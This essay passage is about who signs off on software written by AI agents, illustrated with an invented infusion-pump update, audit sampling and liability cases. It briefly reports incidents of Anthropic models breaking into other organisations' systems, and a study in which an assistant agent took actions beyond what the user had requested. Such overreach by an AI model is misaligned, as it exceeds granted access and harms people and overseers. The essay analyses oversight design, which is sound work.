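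The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect whether their records are accurate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

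In September 2026, Anthropic asked METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, made a similar complaint, that METR was not really independent, and cited old friendships and shared ties to the effective altruism movement. Those ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and a month later METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic's report. But Anthropic had chosen its own investigator, and it could choose a more lenient one next time. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked at the same companies or know each other, so choosing investigators at random would not remove such ties altogether.

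The Gujarat scheme worked partly because someone could go back to the chimney and measure again. Nobody can check in the same way that a model has no hidden aims, so it would be difficult to pay auditors for accuracy until a disaster had shown who was wrong. An inspector could still check whether the auditor saw the unedited material, reran any of the tests, and asked what a misaligned model would have scored. QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, even though it was a separate company from BAE Systems, and an inspector asking questions like these could have found that out in an afternoon.

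## How could an audit-based sign-off be organised?

QinetiQ could approve the Nimrod's safety case without reading it because nobody had to write down what they had examined. An approval would be more useful if the signer were asked for a short statement in five parts. Each part is modelled on a practice already used in some industry, but no existing standard requires the combined statement.

| Part | What the signer writes | Closest existing model |
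|---|---|---|
| 1. Use and risk | What the product is for, where nobody should use it, and what risk the signer accepts | Safety cases, which apply only to a particular use |
| 2. Examined | What the signer personally read, ran or recalculated | The engineer's duty to check drawings before sealing them |
| 3. Relied on | Whose work the signer accepted without repeating it, and why | The Qualified Person's well-founded reliance |
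| 4. Unknown | What nobody checked, and what the checks could not show | "Complies if tested" on a batch certificate; the duty of American executives to disclose weak financial controls |
| 5. Stopping | What would end the approval, and who can withdraw the product | Aerospace rules under which a company decides which conditions keep an approval valid |

The second part may be embarrassingly short, but a signer who writes "none of the code" there at least warns the next reader to check the third part carefully.

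The fourth part is the hardest to fill in, because signers can report only the gaps they know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a way to make a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, disclose more of them by adding three reviews. These check whether the instructions left an important choice open, whether a change of plan needs further checks or the user's approval, and whether the evidence supports the results. In five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex disclosed the key issues only with these reviews. Five selected cases don't show how often this would work, but they suggest that agents can supply material for the fourth part if asked.

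### Three published designs

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes that banks and other regulated companies sort their agents' coding tasks into three tiers:

1. For functions that a regulator considers strategic, such as approving loans, the agent stops until a person has approved its approach. A person must approve again before the code goes live.
2. For most other changes that affect customers, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves its release.
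3. For internal tools, the code goes live automatically and the company monitors it.

The record for every tier includes the classification, the agent's work, the tests and the security scans. For the first two tiers, it also includes the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation. A kind of task can move to a less strict tier if it has had at least 20 clean releases in a row with no anomalies, its rejection rate is below 5% and compliance staff agree. If an anomaly occurs, it moves back immediately.

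Twenty clean releases are weak evidence. They give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of releases go wrong, according to the formula nuclear engineers use for statistical testing.

The sorting rules can also reduce oversight when a task becomes riskier, although Kang states a theorem that adding risk never reduces oversight. A non-strategic internal task goes to the first tier if its code feeds straight into a strategic function. If the same task directly affected customers, it would go to the second tier, which has less oversight, because the check for customer impact comes first. The company could fix this by checking for the link to a strategic function first.

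Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed that agents offer. But the estimate is based on assumed figures, such as 70% of tasks falling into the third tier, not on any company's experience. A planned consultation with five to eight practitioners had not taken place when the paper appeared.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is broader guidance for any organisation that uses agents. It is not binding, according to K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, organisations have to decide whether they can accept the risk that remains after their precautions. They should divide responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.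 For the riskiest of these actions, the approver may have to write a justification. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

IMDA also wants organisations to audit the approvers. Someone who almost never rejects or changes anything, or who answers within seconds, may be approving blindly. This conflicts with Kang's scheme, in which a low rejection rate is a reason to relax oversight. Good agents and careless reviewers both produce few rejections, so a company can't tell from the rate alone which it has. It could find out by slipping some faulty changes into the queue and checking whether reviewers catch them.

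The evidence for IMDA's guidance is feedback from more than 60 companies and case studies that companies contributed. At Tencent, for example, a coding agent may read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. These cases show that companies can run such a system, but they don't show that it prevents harm. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is also reviewing its frameworks, so better evidence may follow.

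In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a company can buy work like any other component if the result is easy to verify and if contracts, professional rules and the law allow another company to take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the company should keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off. An accounting firm might let an outside agent extract figures from invoices, but it has to keep responsibility for the audit opinion, because audit standards require documentation that supports the conclusion. Certification or insurance can make more work transferable.

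The theory fits coding agents well, since their vendors' terms leave responsibility for the code with the customer. But Hydari and Muzaffar support it with economic reasoning and illustrations, and nobody has tested its predictions.

No published trial appears to compare ways of organising a sign-off, and the five-part statement is as untested as the other designs. In the closest experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a personal-assistant agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance for matters such as spending money.

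The group that chose rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who judged each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me" and then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Engineers approving a medical device might behave quite differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of designs that merely add an approval step.

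A trial could give several teams the same releases, some with planted faults, and have them use different forms of sign-off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need, and how well the system recovers. People's tendency to trust automated systems too much appears to vary with the task, the interface and their accountability (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so the teams should do realistic work under realistic pressure.

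### A 30,000-line update to an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a company's agents have written a 30,000-line update that lets the hospital pharmacy send dose settings to the pump by radio. One engineer, reading 2,000 lines a day, could read it all in 15 working days. But the agents finish an update of this size every two weeks, so the engineer would fall further behind each time. The company decides that people will read only the 1,800 lines that control the motor and the alarms, which takes about a day.

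Four people, all invented, sign for different things.

| Signer | Signs for | Has to examine personally |
|---|---|---|
| Inês Duarte, clinical engineer | The specification: it lists the hazards and what the pump must do about each | Incident reports on earlier pumps, and how nurses use them |
| Owen Birch, head of development | The process: people and agents followed the approved steps, and the record is complete | The agents' permissions and instructions, and every skipped or failed check |
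| Leila Haddad, head of testing | Independent testing: her team tested the finished program and read the critical lines | Results for the hazards that could kill a patient |
| Paul Renner, release manager | Release: the pump is safe enough for its stated use | The other three statements, the audit of the record and the list of open problems |

Haddad doesn't report to Birch, and her team uses an AI reviewer from a different vendor than the coding agents. Birch has to look at the agents' instructions because they can contain safety decisions. If somebody told the agents in a chat that a two-second alarm delay doesn't matter, that is now a company rule, though nobody approved it. Hydari and Muzaffar call a build-up of such rules "rule debt" and recommend giving each rule an owner, a version history and tests.

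Birch's statement should also name someone who will maintain the code. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of practitioners wanted evidence of a known maintainer before they would review an AI's change.

Renner's statement might read:

1. This version is for adult wards. Nobody should use it for newborns. I accept that a false alarm may interrupt about one infusion in 2,000.
2. I read the list of 64 hazards, the test results for the 12 that could kill a patient, and the audit report. I read none of the code.
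3. I relied on Haddad's team for the motor and the alarms. In May we planted 40 faults in an earlier version, and the team found 37. I relied on Duarte's list of hazards because she spent two weeks on hospital wards and explained to me how she had searched for them.
4. No person has read the other 28,200 lines. Nobody has tested this version with batteries more than four years old, so hospitals must replace those first.
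5. This approval ends if anyone changes the program. Any of the four signers can stop shipments. Hospitals must stop using this version if a pump delivers over 10% more than the set rate.

A Qualified Person would recognise most of this, but the planted faults are an addition that gives Renner a reason to trust the team that does not depend on its reputation. If the company hired an outside laboratory instead, he would need a comparable reason to trust it. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A certificate of that kind could help if it covered this sort of testing.

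### How many entries to audit

The record of the update has 6,000 entries, too many for anyone to trace back to the original evidence. An auditor can check a random sample. Suppose that 2% of the entries are unsupported, meaning that the log mentions a test or an approval for which no adequate evidence exists. The formula for statistical testing also gives the number of entries, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

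*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The auditor therefore needs to check 149 entries, which takes about 25 hours at ten minutes each. Somebody outside Birch's department should draw the sample after the record closes, so that nobody knows in advance which entries will be checked.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every unsupported entry they check. If the auditor misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. Comparing each entry with the laboratory's original data, including failed runs, makes misses less likely.

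A random sample is also unlikely to find a single forgery. If only one of the 6,000 entries is false, the sample of 149 has about a 2.5% chance of including it. The company should therefore check every entry that concerns the 12 deadly hazards and sample only the rest. If the auditor finds an unsupported entry, the company should look for others with the same cause, as nuclear operators do with software faults. The auditor then has to draw a new sample.

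### Who answers for three failures

Suppose the update harms a patient in the European Union in 2028. The company will probably have to compensate her whichever of the following failures caused the harm, because compensation there does not depend on fault. Moral responsibility and professional duty depend much more on who did what.

In the first case, a technician in Haddad's team records a six-hour battery test as a 72-hour one. The new software drains the battery, and a pump stops while delivering a heart drug. The technician is morally to blame and may also face prosecution. A dead battery is one of the 12 deadly hazards, so Haddad's team had to check the original test data. If nobody did, Haddad failed in her professional duty, even though she knew nothing of the fraud. She probably did not fail in that duty if her team checked the data but the technician had forged it too, well enough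 to deceive a careful checker.

Renner had good reason to rely on the team and is not to blame, unless he ignored a warning. But his evidence was weaker than he may have thought, because the planted faults had shown him that the team was skilled, but not that everyone in it was honest.

In the second case, the specification omits a hazard. A nurse changes an empty bag just as new settings arrive from the pharmacy, and the pump repeats the large opening dose. The software does what the specification requires, so the statements by Birch and Haddad are still true. Duarte's statement is false because the list was incomplete.

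That alone doesn't mean she failed in her duty. If two incident reports on an earlier pump described the same problem, a competent engineer would have found them. If a thorough search would have turned up nothing, she met the professional standard and was unlucky. How much moral blame she deserves also depends on why she missed the reports. She deserves much more if she didn't bother to open them than if her manager allowed two days for a job that takes two weeks, in which case much of the blame belongs to the manager.

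In the third case, the motor runs too fast when three rare events happen within the same thousandth of a second. The team tested each event separately and in pairs, and two engineers read the relevant code without seeing the problem. If no reasonable check would have found it, nobody is to blame, and nobody failed in a professional duty before the release. On Kiener's view of responsibility, the signers still owe the patient an explanation. They also have new duties from the moment the first report arrives. Renner would commit a wrong of his own if he waited a week to stop shipments because he wanted more data.

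The company would probably still have to pay. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect would be hard to prove, because an engineer who had thought of that combination could have tested it with ordinary equipment.

### Does the narrower statement still mean anything?

A critic could object that the company has replaced one impressive promise with four modest ones, and that perhaps nobody vouches for the pump itself if each signer vouches only for what they can check. The pump could be dangerous even if Birch truthfully certifies the process behind it and Haddad truthfully certifies that it passed her tests.

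The company remains liable for the product whatever its staff have signed, so the patient can claim compensation without working out which of the four made a mistake. But this liability doesn't give the signatures any meaning, and a company might decide that paying an occasional claim is cheaper than testing properly.

A better reply is that Renner certifies that the pump is safe enough for adult wards, not just that the files are complete, and the evidence may prove him wrong. Farrag and Saber examined what an ordinary approval records and found no claim specific enough to refute. The company can also adopt a version of Missouri's old rule for engineers, under which a signer answered for everything they had not expressly excluded. Renner would then answer for whatever Duarte, Birch and Haddad have not taken on, including how the new radio settings affect the alarms.

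The objection has more force against the fourth part. A lawyer will soon suggest writing "undetected faults may remain" in every statement, which is always true, so the hospital learns nothing from it. The company could require that each unknown lead to a further test, a limit on use, or a named executive's acceptance of the risk. The untested batteries, for example, led to an instruction to replace old ones. Renner should delete any sentence that would fit every product, because it could not lead to anything so definite.

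The narrower statement can still mislead people who never see it. If the hospital receives only the word "approved", its nurses may assume that somebody read all the code. The company should send the hospital at least the first, fourth and fifth parts.

### Can the signer refuse?

A named signer is also convenient to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, including some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. It treats this reviewer as a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. On this view, the company remains accountable, and the approvals are evidence that its oversight system failed. But no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work, so a reviewer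 can't count on a judge to agree.

The company's liability protects Renner's savings better than it protects his job. After an accident, managers can pay the patient, dismiss Renner, and announce that they have dealt with the problem.

The power to refuse gives him more protection, if it is real. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones with AI support, argues that it would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible if the system offered them only one suitable option and one unsuitable one. Renner would be in a similar position if the company responded to a refusal by simply asking a colleague who was more willing to sign. A refusal should therefore stop the release until a named executive overrules it in writing, with Renner's reasons attached. The executive then becomes the signer. But this would not make Renner refuse when he should. In Yan's experiment, the people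 who set rules in advance could refuse any action that the agent asked about, yet they approved more than half of the unrequested ones.

People are more likely to use the power if they have time to find a reason. If Renner needs 30 hours to prepare a statement and has 120 hours a month for this work, he can sign four releases a month. If the company updates each of its five pump models twice a month, it needs either three people like him or fewer updates. The limit should be in hours, because a limit on the number of releases would encourage managers to combine two updates into one. Some programmers already want limits of this kind. Of the 171 practitioners who gave Rahman and colleagues a specific team rule for AI changes, 30 proposed controls on the volume of those changes.

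Protection for refusing is the hardest condition to verify. Boeing's managers could influence the pay of the employees who represented the FAA, and engineers who know who decides on promotions can feel pressure without being threatened. Somebody outside the product's management should therefore set Renner's pay. The board should see every refusal and learn a year later what has happened to the person who made it. If nobody has refused anything for three years, the board could have someone prepare a release that plainly should be refused and check whether it is approved.

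A company of ten people can't arrange all this. Its testers will work for whoever runs development, and its release manager may own shares. It could hire an outside firm for the testing, but someone inside the company still has to sign for the release. If that person is asked to approve eight releases in a month but has time for only four, they should refuse the other four. If they sign under pressure, they should at least write in the fourth part how many hours they had.
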